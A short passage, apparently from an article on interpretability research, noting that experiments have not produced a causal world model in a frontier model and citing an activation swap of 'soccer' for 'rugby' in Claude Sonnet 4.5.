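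None of these experiments produced a causal world model in a frontier model. Activation swaps do work in large commercial models, as Anthropic showed by swapping "soccer" for "rugby" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in that experiment the researchers could easily tell what the right answer was.
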